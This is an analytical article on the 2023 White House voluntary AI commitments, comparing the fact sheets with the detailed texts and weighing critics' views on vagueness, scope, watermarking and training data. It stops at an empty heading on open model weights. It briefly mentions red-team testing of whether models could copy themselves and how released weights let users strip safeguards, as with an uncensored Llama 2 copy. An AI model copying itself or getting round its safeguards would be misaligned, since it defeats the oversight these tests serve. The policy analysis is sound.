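# How critics and defenders judged the 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments

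## What the companies promised in July and September 2023

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises technology companies made to the Biden administration about the safety, security and trustworthiness of their AI models. Seven companies made them on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). No law required companies to sign, and academics, advocacy groups, journalists and members of Congress immediately began arguing over the promises' value.

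Generative AI tools, which produce new text, images or other content after training on large amounts of existing material, had opened to the public in late 2022, months before the companies made their promises. The best known was OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported that the tools fascinated the public but also raised worries that they could trick people and spread disinformation. Congress had passed no general AI law. Harris (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for members of Congress, counted at least 40 bills with AI provisions in the new Congress by June 2023, none of them enacted. Earlier AI statutes mostly dealt with research at federal science agencies and the government's own use of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025)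 still reported no federal law establishing broad authority to regulate AI.

In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The administration had already secured one small commitment before the meeting. Major AI companies would open their models to public testing by thousands of people at DEF CON, a large hacker convention, an official told reporters in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). By July the administration was drafting an executive order, according to an official cited in Roll Call's *Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says* (2023), and was working with Congress on legislation. The companies could start on the voluntary commitments in the meantime. The White House also consulted twenty other governments about the commitments, including those of Japan,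 the United Kingdom, Kenya and Chile.

The White House issued two documents for each round, and they can give readers different ideas of what the companies promised. One is a press fact sheet that sums up each promise in a sentence or two. The July fact sheet is *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The other is a longer text that includes the conditions attached to the promises. The July version, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has a cover page followed by three pages of promises. OpenAI reprinted the promises on its website without the cover page and described the process as coordinated by the White House.

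### The eight promises

The July detailed text follows. Under a scope clause near its top, any promise that mentions particular models applies only to generative models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. Below, "in scope" describes models that meet this condition.

The companies promised, to begin with, internal and external red-teaming: testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave dangerously or break its safeguards. The method comes from cybersecurity, where friendly attackers look for holes before hostile ones find them. Biden's later executive order, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines it as a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities, and lists harmful or discriminatory outputs among the flaws. Under the July text a signatory must develop a "multi-faceted, specialized,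 and detailed" red-teaming regime, with help from independent experts, for all major public releases of new models in scope. It must give significant attention to five areas:

- whether the system makes it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- whether it can help someone discover or exploit weaknesses in computer systems (the text allows that this ability also has defensive uses, and that a company might reasonably leave it in)
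- what happens when the model interacts with other systems and uses tools, including any capacity to control physical equipment
- whether the model can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

In the same promise, the companies also agreed to advance research on AI safety, including interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its outputs) and ways to make models harder to misuse. They agreed to publicly disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures as well.

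On information sharing, signatories promise to set up or join a forum in which companies develop and adopt shared standards for the safety of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. The text cites the AI Risk Management Framework, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, as an example of such standards. The forum "can" also help members exchange information about new capabilities and threats, such as attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Signatories also promise to engage closely with governments, civil society and academia in this work, "as appropriate".

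Two promises concern security. One protects model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. These numbers determine how the model responds to an input, according to the *Glossary* of NTIA, a telecommunications agency within the Commerce Department. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. NTIA adds that people who have the weights of an openly released model can remove superficial safeguards against misuse. Signatories therefore promise to treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as core intellectual property. They must limit access to staff whose jobs require it, keep the weights in a suitably secure environment, and run a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees or others with access who might steal or leak the weights. The programme must match the protection that the company gives its most valuable trade secrets. The promise does not prevent a company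 from publishing its weights.

The other security promise covers flaws that a company's own testing misses. Many software firms run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses and report them responsibly. Each signatory agrees to offer bounties, contests or prizes for reports of weaknesses in the systems covered by the commitments, or to add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty. These weaknesses include unsafe behaviour by the AI as well as conventional security holes.

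The remaining four promises come under the heading of trust, and the one on marking AI-generated content has the most detailed conditions. Signatories agree to develop robust provenance systems, watermarking systems or both for audio and visual content. A watermark is a signal inside the content, usually one that software can detect but people cannot see or hear. Provenance data is a record that travels with the content and shows where it came from. The promise applies to publicly available systems in scope that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking system. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user. Companies must also build tools that let people check whether a piece of content came from their system, and work with other firms and standards bodies on a common technical framework. The promise does not cover written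 text, or audiovisual content that people can readily tell from reality or that a company designed to be recognisable as AI output, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

In the sixth commitment, the companies promise to publish a report for every significant new public release in scope. Each report must cover the safety evaluations the company carried out, performance limitations that affect how people should use the model, societal risks such as those involving fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing of whether the model was fit to deploy. Companies may withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

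The heading of the promise on societal risks is about research and names bias, discrimination and privacy as subjects. In the broader text below it, companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse and harm on their products), advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children, and managing AI's risks proactively.

Lastly, signatories agree to support the research and development of frontier AI systems that can help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change, the early detection and prevention of cancer, and cyber threats. They will also support education and training that help students and workers prosper from AI, and help citizens understand what the technology can and cannot do.

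### Where the fact sheet is broader

The detailed text uses the words "in scope" or "within scope" in five of the eight promises: those on red-teaming, model weights, vulnerability reports, marking content, and public reports. The fact sheet has no scope clause and refers to the companies' "AI systems" in general. Several of its summaries also go further than the corresponding promises in other ways.

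| Subject | Fact sheet | Detailed text |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external security testing of "AI systems" before release | Red-teaming for major public releases of new models in scope |
| Information | Sharing information with industry, governments, civil society and academia | Setting up or joining a forum that can help companies share information |
| Model weights | Agreement that companies should release weights only when they intend to and have considered the security risks | Protection of unreleased weights of models in scope |
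| Vulnerabilities | Reporting by outsiders, so that companies can find and fix problems quickly | Rewards for reports on systems in scope; no timetable for repairs |
| AI-generated content | Mechanisms by which users know "when content is AI generated" | Marks on audio and visual content only, from new public systems in scope |
| Public reports | Reports on the companies' "AI systems" | Reports on significant new public releases in scope |
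| Societal risks | Research, and a commitment to release AI that mitigates the risks | Research, and general support for safety, privacy and child protection |

The fact sheet refers to "content" of any sort, so a reader would expect some technical means of recognising that a convincing but false news article was written by a chatbot. The detailed text requires none, because it covers only audio and visual content. The White House gave reporters the narrower version before the announcement, and Roll Call described a plan to label audio and video.

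The fact sheet and the detailed text also differ on when testing happens. The fact sheet places it before release. In the detailed text, that condition appears on the cover page, where the White House sets out a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, but the red-teaming promise refers only to testing "for" major releases. The reporting promise implies some testing before release, because it covers the tests a company used to judge whether a model was fit to deploy.

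Biden's summary at the July event was closer to the fact sheet. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), he told the executives that companies had an obligation to make sure their technology was safe before release, and called the promises "real" and "concrete".

But the fact sheet also leaves out some of the most specific things the companies agreed to do: the tests for self-replication, the tools for checking where a piece of content came from, the publication of red-teaming procedures and the support for training workers.

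### What changed in September

Most of the White House's detailed September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, repeats the July text word for word. The introduction, the scope clause and the first two promises contain new wording, but everything from the promise on model weights onwards is unchanged.

The July signatories promised to give significant attention to all five risk areas in their red-teaming. In September the White House added the words "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A company whose model only produces pictures could then argue that it need not test whether the model could help with chemical weapons.

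A second addition requires red-teaming and information sharing to be done "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The reference to law adds little, because both versions already begin by declaring the promises consistent with existing laws and regulations. The reference to contracts is new, and a company that had promised a client confidentiality could cite that contract as a reason not to share something with the forum.

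The introduction also gained a sentence recognising that "different AI actors have different responsibilities", depending on their role in developing and using AI systems, and that companies should prioritise risks according to what each system can do. The September group was more varied than July's and included Nvidia, which is best known for its chips, and Scale AI, which prepares training data, alongside developers of generative models such as Cohere and Stability AI. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that some signatories largely do not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights fits them poorly.

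The scope clause changed as well: its measure became the signatory's own most advanced model instead of the best in the industry.

The press summary includes none of these qualifications. The White House's September fact sheet describes the eight promises in almost the same terms as July's, again referring to testing "AI systems" and marking "content".

### How long the promises were to last

In both detailed texts, the companies say they intend the promises "to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Neither version gives an end date, names a regulation that would count as a replacement, or explains who would decide that a replacement was in force. Individual companies may promise more.

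The White House called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" on the July cover page, and wrote that AI would require new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement. The September detailed text lacks that passage because it has no cover page, but in the accompanying fact sheet the White House described the promises as "an important bridge to government action".

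## The complaint that the promises were vague and mostly not new

Sceptics of the July announcement repeatedly complained that the promises were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them, and that most of them described things the companies already did. The complaints are connected, because a company can more easily meet a loosely worded promise with its existing practices.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, raised both complaints in *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?* (2023), which went through the eight promises one at a time.

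### Roose's assessment, promise by promise

Roose wrote that the promise to test models before release was hardly new, because all seven companies already red-teamed theirs, and that the White House had given little detail about what the tests should be or who should run them. He still saw some value in having companies commit publicly to continue testing. He wanted the industry to agree on a standard set of safety tests and the government to help pay for them, because a company that funds and oversees its own tests has a conflict of interest. As an example to follow, he cited the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tested whether unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves.

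Roose also found the promise to share information a little vague. Several companies already published papers about their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic published "system cards" describing the steps they had taken to make a model safer. But OpenAI had declined to reveal GPT-4's size or how much data it was trained on, citing competition and safety. Roose wondered whether the promise would oblige OpenAI to publish such facts, and guessed that the White House mostly wanted companies to warn one another about risks.

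Roose thought the promise to protect model weights was straightforward, and people in the industry told him it was uncontroversial. The promise on outside reports of flaws puzzled him because he could not tell what reporting system the White House had in mind. He thought watermarking was an interesting idea that left a lot of room for interpretation. He considered public reports sensible, but asked how often companies would publish them and in how much detail, and he doubted that companies whose own models had surprised them could describe a model's abilities in advance. He found the promise to prioritise research on societal risks about as fuzzy as a promise could be. He expected few people to object to the last promise, which was to use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

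Overall he judged the deal more symbolic than substantive, since it had no means of enforcement and the companies were already taking many of the precautions. He still called it a reasonable first step, because the seven companies had come forward early, while earlier technology companies had dealt with the government only once they were in trouble.

Roose based his questions on the wording of the fact sheet. The detailed text answers some of them, such as what sort of scheme would attract reports of flaws and how often companies would publish their own reports. Neither document answers his questions about who does the testing or what it means to prioritise research.

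### What the companies were already doing

There was good evidence that the promises were mostly not new. The Washington Post's *Top Tech Firms Sign White House Pledge To Mitigate AI Risks* (2023) reported that OpenAI had brought in outside professionals to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it widely, and that Google had already announced it was developing watermarks. The London law firm Slaughter and May noted that companies would red-team their models before release in any case, and that the promise had no detail on what the tests would look like or who would do them. The firm also asked whether companies that already published only some facts about their models would now have to publish more than they wanted to.

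The management scholar Robert Seamans, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies’ AI Commitments to the White House*, thought that all seven companies "surely already" tested their products, and that only the use of outside testers was new. Even that was not new at OpenAI, which had used outsiders to test GPT-4. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, went further, saying that every promise except watermarking was relatively easy to fulfil and that some companies could perhaps say they had already fulfilled them. Yakov Bart, a professor quoted in Northeastern University's *Leading Tech Companies Sign White House Pledge to Develop Responsible AI Testing* (2023), said the agreement appeared merely to endorse what the companies were already doing.

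Some of the promises also matched the companies' commercial interests. Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), pointed out in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that this cost alone gave companies a reason to guard the model's weights.

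But the critics' examples came mainly from the best-known developers, and red-teaming at OpenAI doesn't show what Inflection did. The examples also covered only parts of each promise. Testing models for offensive language was red-teaming, but the July text required attention to all five risk areas. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published enough for Wang and colleagues to credit them with covering all five.

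Four of the companies soon went beyond their existing practices on at least one promise. Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. They may have planned it beforehand, and Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not founding members.

### The charge of public relations

Consumer Watchdog's *The White House AI Guidelines*, by Justin Kloczko, was harsher than Roose's column. Kloczko, who covers technology for the California advocacy group, wrote on 27 July that the deal looked more like a public relations move than meaningful action. He asked what kind of information companies would have to share with governments, who the public reports were for, and how specific they had to be. He called the promise to tackle disease and climate change hollow because companies had already been using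 it to sell AI to the public.

Kloczko misread the watermarking promise when he wrote that chatbots fall outside it because the text excludes "AI assistants". That phrase refers only to the assistants' default voices. A chatbot's written answers do fall outside the promise, but only because it never covered text.

As an alternative, Kloczko wanted an executive order requiring companies to follow two documents the government had already published, the AI Risk Management Framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Companies would have to document that their systems were safe, test algorithms for discrimination and let people opt out of automated decisions. Some of these duties are more definite than anything in the eight promises. But the framework's tests of trustworthy AI are a list of seven characteristics, such as "safe" and "fair with harmful biases managed", and someone would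 still have to decide how safe a system must be.

Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the commitments disappointing and relatively vague. Ritu Jyoti, an analyst at the research firm IDC, called them a great start but said they had to develop into more concrete action.

In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023), policy analysts at the Washington think tank New America, gave the companies more credit than Kloczko had. They called the promises "reasonably detailed statements of intent" but found them vague on accountability, enforcement and timelines. They wanted target dates for watermarks and public reports, since companies racing to release products would otherwise have little reason to put transparency first.

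The watermarking promise applies only once a company has a watermarking system, and the White House set no deadline for developing one. A company could keep the promise while working slowly on a watermark for years and releasing several image generators that don't mark their pictures.

### No link between test results and release

In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, the researchers Ee and O'Brien noted that the promises do not explain how red-teaming results will affect the decision to release a model. The companies did not promise any formal process for using the results in that decision. For example, Ee and O'Brien pointed out, the promises do not specify whether senior staff must receive the results before they approve or stop a release.

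Suppose outside chemists find that a new model could usefully help someone trying to make a nerve agent. Under the detailed text, the company has no stated duty to delay the release, add safeguards or repeat the test. It may also omit the finding from its public report if disclosure would be irresponsible. That exception is reasonable, since a detailed account could help the wrong people, but it also means the public might never hear of the result most relevant to the decision to release the model.

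The White House came closest to a rule on releases when it said, on the cover page of the July document, that companies have a duty to make their products safe before releasing them. But that duty is not in the list of promises, and the document sets no standard for safety. Tomo Lazovich, a research scientist at Northeastern, worried that the participating companies would decide for themselves what "safe" meant for their models.

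The fact sheet has a similar gap on model weights, which it allows a company to release once it has considered the security risks. Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, called this a "gaping hole". A company could consider the risks and release the weights however serious they were. Scharre noted that an uncensored version of one of Meta's Llama 2 models had appeared online a day after Meta released the family.

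### What a checker would need to know

The promise of external red-teaming is among the most detailed of the eight, which makes it a fair test of the complaint about vagueness. Imagine an outside checker who has full access to a company's records and wants to decide whether the company kept this promise for a new model in scope. The checker would need answers to roughly these questions:

| Question | What the July detailed text provides | Answered? |
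|---|---|---|
| Which releases need testing? | "Major public releases of new models within scope"; no definition of "major" | Partly |
| Who tests? | Company staff and "independent domain experts"; nothing on who chooses or pays the experts, or how many there must be | Partly |
| What must they test for? | Five areas of risk, each needing "significant attention" | Mostly |
| How long do they get? | Nothing | No |
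| Which version do they test? | Nothing | No |
| What access do they get, for example with safeguards switched off? | Nothing | No |
| What counts as failure? | Nothing | No |
| What must the company do after a failure? | Nothing | No |
| What must it publish? | Its procedures and the results of adversarial testing, with an exception for some dangerous capabilities | Mostly |

Seamans had asked several of these questions in 2023, including whether the government would certify the testers and how long testing would take. Reporters raised the first of them too. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) noted that the promises did not detail who would audit the technology. Michigan Public (2023) gave the upcoming DEF CON event as one example of outside testing, but reported no clear outline of who the other testers would be or how companies would select them. External testing could mean volunteers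 at a hacker convention or a small team of weapons specialists, who would do very different work.

Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the promises don't say whether experts will test the model immediately before release or an earlier version. Developers keep training and adjusting a model after outsiders first see it, so accurate findings about an earlier version might not describe the model that the public receives.

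Under this wording, one company could hire five specialists, one for each area of risk, and give each of them two days with an early version through an ordinary chat window. Another could hire fifty, give them two months with the final version, and let them switch off its safeguards. Both could say they had drawn on independent experts and covered all five areas. A critic could reply that two days is not "significant attention", or that the first company's programme is not "detailed", but the text has no measure that would settle the argument. Fist made a related point about the commitments in general, that doing something on paper can be very different from doing it well enough to reduce the risk.

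The promise does rule some things out. A company would break it by releasing a major new model that it covers without using any outside expert. A signatory to the July text would also break it by ignoring self-replication altogether. Someone with access to the records could quickly check for either breach.

The seventh promise, to "prioritize research on societal risks", is hard to check. The detailed text sets no amount of research, share of spending, list of subjects or date. A checker would also need to know what the company must put this research ahead of and which year's budget to compare it with. A company could halve its research group and still claim to have prioritised the remaining work. Only a company that did no such research would clearly break the promise.

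Ambiguous wording also seems to have made it harder to judge whether companies kept the promises. Two of the researchers in the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues separately made 480 yes-or-no judgements about whether companies had met parts of the promises, and they agreed on 75.6% of them. Random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. The team had already broken the promises into 30 narrower parts, but still named ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements, along with uneven public documentation.

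### How far the replies go

Defenders could answer that nobody in July 2023 knew how to write a precise testing requirement. The detailed text describes evaluations of models, including red-teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the companies promise to advance it. Caleb Withers, a research assistant at CNAS, wrote that there was no straightforward way to find the full extent of a model's dangerous capabilities, and he welcomed the emphasis on outside testing for that reason. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, the director of research at Northeastern's AI institute, said that nobody knew how to do the external testing the White House wanted. He meant this as a criticism, but it also helps to excuse the drafters for not specifying what a model had to do to pass.

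Later experience supports them on this point. The British government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, evaluated 16 models in its first year and reported that no single test was enough. It combined automated questions with red-teaming by specialists and described the field as "still very much an open science".

This reply explains why the promise has no definition of failure, but not most of the other gaps in the table. Without any advance in the science of testing, the companies could have promised to give outside experts the final version for thirty days and to show the experts' report to the chief executive. They could also have promised to publish their own criteria for failure before each test, even if those criteria differed between companies. A more likely explanation for some of these gaps is that seven competitors had to accept the same text. Ee and O'Brien were not surprised that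 the announcement contained no consensus on releasing model weights, since Meta published some of its most advanced models and most of the other companies were more reluctant to do so.

Such pledges were still imprecise three years later. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new White House commitment in September 2026 that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. According to Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, the agreement lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The companies had three more years of experience with testing by then, so immature science cannot fully explain the loose wording.

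The objection that companies were already doing these things has a different answer, which is that companies can let a practice lapse, and a public promise makes it more embarrassing to do so. Roose made a version of this point about testing. The policy researcher Nonnecke (2023) gave the strongest evidence for it in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*. She wrote that during the technology layoffs of the preceding months, companies had cut trust and safety staff first, reduced or stopped research, and made it more expensive for outside researchers to study their systems. A promise to maintain such work had some value while companies were cutting it. A senior White House official, speaking anonymously to The Washington Post, made the larger claim that the pledge would raise standards across the industry.

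How well this works depends on whether outsiders would notice a company breaking a promise. They can see whether a company releases a major new model with a public report. Ben Buchanan, the White House's adviser on AI, told MLex that companies had kept this promise by publishing reports on their tests with major new systems. Some of them had done so before July 2023, though, so it is hard to know how much the promise contributed. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a company gradually giving its trust and safety team less influence. Nonnecke's examples of cuts mostly concern work covered by the promise on societal risks, which has the weakest wording.

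Even a clear public position may not last. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that companies had once broadly prohibited military work, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others were now trying to work with the military. Companies abandoned the ban openly, even though it is far easier to check than a promise to prioritise research.

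## The complaint that the promises left out most AI systems and many harms

When seven companies made the commitments in July 2023, the scope clause excluded every model the public could already use from the five promises about particular models. Critics objected that this left out nearly all the AI people dealt with. They also listed subjects that no promise covered, such as the use of artists' work in training and the environmental harm caused by AI.

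### What the scope clause covered

In July the White House limited these five promises to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It named some of the models a new one would have to beat: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

The text provides no way to measure whether one model is "overall" more powerful than another. If a model were better than GPT-4 at chemistry but worse at most other things, its maker could reasonably conclude that the promises did not cover it. The clause compares image generators with other image generators but includes no comparison for models that produce speech, music or video.

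For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to the "current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This version covers more releases from companies behind the leaders, because a company can improve on its own best model without catching up with them.

Both versions use the word "current", which could mean as of the day the company signed or the day it releases the new model. The difference didn't matter at first. If a July signatory had released a chatbot weaker than GPT-4 in August 2023, the chatbot would have fallen outside the promises on either reading, because GPT-4 was still the leading model. The company had not promised to have outside experts test such a chatbot, reward people who found flaws in it or publish a report on it, even if millions of people used it.

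Suppose that in late 2023 Inflection and Cohere had each released a model that was better than its own last one but not as good as GPT-4. The promises would have covered the model from Cohere, which signed in September, but not the one from Inflection, which signed in July, even if the two models were equally capable and equally risky.

A hiring tool that scores job applicants is outside both versions because it doesn't generate anything. Some hiring tools run on a large generative model, and the maker of that model might have to test it for bias but would not have to test how well it chose between applicants for a particular job. The promise to research societal risks has no scope limit and mentions discrimination, but it does not require a company to test any product.

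The reading of "current" matters more for later releases:

| Model | July text, compared with July 2023 | July text, compared at release | September text, compared with September 2023 | September text, compared at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than GPT-4, released in August 2023 | Not covered | Not covered | Promises not yet made | Promises not yet made |
| Better than its maker's last model but not GPT-4, released in late 2023 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
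| Better than its maker's last model and GPT-4 but not a rival's newest, released in 2025 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Better than GPT-4 but weaker than its maker's own best, released in 2025 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Hiring tool that only scores applicants | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The White House could have added a date to make clear whether new models should be compared with those available at signing or with the latest ones. The July list of named models suggests a fixed comparison, but the word "frontier" suggests a moving one, since the frontier of a technology normally advances. If the comparison is fixed, the promises cover more releases each year, until they include even small, cheap models. If it moves, the July promises cover only a model that beats every other company's, and a signatory can release any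 number of lesser models without testing them.

### Why the promises concentrated on the most powerful models

One argument for starting with new and more powerful models was safety. *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, pointed out that models often develop unexpected abilities during training, so developers need to screen for dangerous ones. Developers know more about a model that resembles those already in use.

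Tim Fist told CNAS that frontier models were an important category to regulate, but he cautioned that the promises covered only systems more capable than GPT-4. They also seemed to exclude narrow systems, meaning those built for one kind of task. Fist thought that regulating narrow systems would matter too, but that getting voluntary promises from their makers would be "near impossible" because so many organisations could build them. Few could build a frontier model, and the seven July signatories included most of those with the necessary expertise and computing power.

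Some critics wanted promises from everyone who builds AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Nextgov that the commitments must extend to "any entities building systems that impact people's lives" (*Lawmaker pushes AI companies for more safety and security commitments*). Those entities would include banks, hospitals, employers and thousands of software firms, and the White House could hardly have negotiated with them all.

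But Fist's point doesn't explain why the seven companies, which were already in talks with the White House, promised so little about their own weaker models. Having weapons specialists examine every minor release would have been wasteful, but the companies could have promised lighter tests for less capable models, or a short public report on each one.

Narrow systems can also create some of the dangers the red-teaming promise addresses. Caleb Withers gave CNAS the example of researchers who reversed the aim of a generative tool for discovering medicines, so that it found thousands of potential chemical weapons. Such a tool can't write an essay or hold a conversation, so it would probably not count as "overall" more powerful than GPT-4.

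Venkatasubramanian also complained that the promises had a "narrow safety and security framing". He wanted them to cover civil rights, opportunities for advancement and access to vital services. The promises mention bias and discrimination several times, but under the scope clause companies have to test for bias only in their most advanced generative models, which excludes much of the software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job.

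### Senator Warner's letters

Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the most detailed attempt to widen the promises. He wrote to President Biden on 24 July, three days after the announcement, in a letter included in his office's *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (2023). Warner applauded the commitments, writing that they could "materially reduce" a range of security and safety risks and might shape how developers of leading models worked.

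He also objected to the commitments' limited scope. Less capable models could be misused or hacked too, he wrote, and could produce the most frequent examples of misuse because more people used them. Developers had also released a growing number of highly capable open-source models, which would benefit from similar commitments before release. Companies did not appear inclined to extend the commitments to either group.

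Warner said the promises largely applied to the companies' most advanced products, but the July clause excluded every product they had on the market.

His letter to Biden made three requests:

- that the administration get companies to extend all the commitments to less capable models
- that it seek "lightweight consumer-facing commitments" against the worst kinds of abuse
- that it work more closely with AI companies, their customers and independent researchers to track national security risks

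In his second request, Warner asked companies to use their development practices, licence terms and monitoring after release to prevent four things. These were sexual images of people made without their consent, social scoring (rating people on their behaviour), real-time facial recognition where no legal protections applied, and help with malicious hacking or making biological or chemical agents.

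Warner was asking companies to restrict what customers did with their products, which the eight promises barely touch, so extending the scope clause would not have achieved this. A company can red-team an image generator, report on it and watermark its pictures, and customers may still use it to make fake nude images of their classmates. A watermark would at most help show that the images were fake. Facial recognition and many kinds of social scoring don't involve generative models at all.

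Warner made his third request because companies had confided to his committee that they would not know how best to report malicious activity, such as a suspected break-in to their networks or a foreign group using their tools to improve malware. The commitments include a promise to work towards sharing information with governments, but the detailed text doesn't name an agency to contact. Warner urged Biden to follow a provision in a pending intelligence bill that would require a strategy for this.

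On 16 August, Warner (2023) wrote to the heads of all seven signatories. He thanked them for joining and noted that the promises covered much of what he had asked for in letters that April. He repeated his requests about weaker models and consumer-facing promises, and added child sexual abuse material to the abuses he wanted companies to prevent.

He also wrote to six companies that had not signed (Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI), saying he had hoped to see them among the participants. He asked whether they were talking to the administration about joining, whether they already did some or all of what the commitments described and, if not, whether they were willing to promise it. He also asked whether they would make further promises about the abuses on his list and what else they thought the commitments should include. The accompanying press release,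 the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (2023), described the commitments as "not fully comprehensive in scope or in participation".

None of the thirteen companies appears to have published a reply to Warner's letters. Scale AI and Stability AI signed the commitments less than four weeks later, and Apple signed in July 2024. Databricks, Midjourney and Mistral AI are not among the sixteen signatories. The letters may have encouraged Scale AI and Stability AI to sign, but both could already have been in talks with the White House, a possibility Warner allowed for in his first question.

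Warner got little of what he wanted in the wording. The new scope clause in September partly met his request by covering some models weaker than the industry's best, but it still excluded everything already on sale. The text also contains none of the consumer-facing promises he sought.

### AI-written text

The marking promise covers only audio and visual content, and several critics noted that this leaves out text, the main product of chatbots. In his comments to CNAS, Withers called the omission a "missed opportunity" because the most powerful systems of the time mostly produced text, and a promise would have encouraged companies to explore ways of watermarking it. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that text-based disinformation campaigns remained a concern as a result. They could not tell whether technical or political difficulties had kept text out.

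Text is hard to watermark. Withers noted that people can generally defeat a text watermark by paraphrasing, but that they can also defeat an image watermark by editing the picture. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, said in Hyperallergic's *Artists Skeptical of US Agreements with AI Companies* that nobody had a robust way to watermark either text or images. The companies promised to work on watermarking images even though that problem was unsolved, so they could have promised the same for text.

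Some supporters didn't realise that the watermarking promise left out text. In The Batch's *ChatGPT Performance Drifts, Apple Grapples With Generative AI*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, praised watermarking as the one measurable promise. He argued that companies would be reluctant to introduce watermarks alone, because they could lose customers to rivals whose output was unmarked, and that the government could reduce this pressure by getting the major companies to act together. But his example was a business that uses a language model to write marketing material and doesn't want readers to know. The promise didn't cover that material, so the competitive pressure he described remained. The Center for AI Safety made the same mistake when it told its readers that the watermarks would distinguish AI output from text written by humans.

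The scope clause also means that a July signatory has to mark pictures only if they come from an image generator better than the best already released. A less advanced generator is exempt, even if it can produce a convincing fake photograph.

### Training data, artists and the environment

Companies train generative models on huge collections of text and images, much of it made by people who never agreed to this use. The commitments do not require them to disclose what is in those collections. The Center for AI Safety listed this as a gap and noted that the data probably included large amounts of copyrighted work. In April, Warner had asked several of the companies for better documentation of their training data, one of his requests that the promises did not meet.

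On 12 July, nine days before the White House announcement, the illustrator Karla Ortiz told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies used artists' work "without consent, credit, or compensation", Hyperallergic reported. After the announcement, Deana Igelsrud of the Concept Art Association, which supports artists who design characters and scenes for films and games, complained that the White House had been meeting AI executives while leaving creators out of the discussions entirely.

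The companies had an obvious reason to avoid promising to disclose their training data. Google, Meta and OpenAI already faced lawsuits over alleged copyright infringement and misuse of personal information, and a list of what they had trained on could have helped the plaintiffs. Such a promise would have hurt the companies more than most of the promises they did make.

Abhishek Gupta, the founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, called the commitments a welcome change in *Moving the needle on the voluntary AI commitments to the White House*, but found a focus on reducing environmental impact "notably missing". He noted that this impact can be significant for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. The companies did promise to support AI that helps with climate change. They could also have promised to include the energy used in training in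 each public report, which would have been simple to write and fairly easy to check.

### Open model weights

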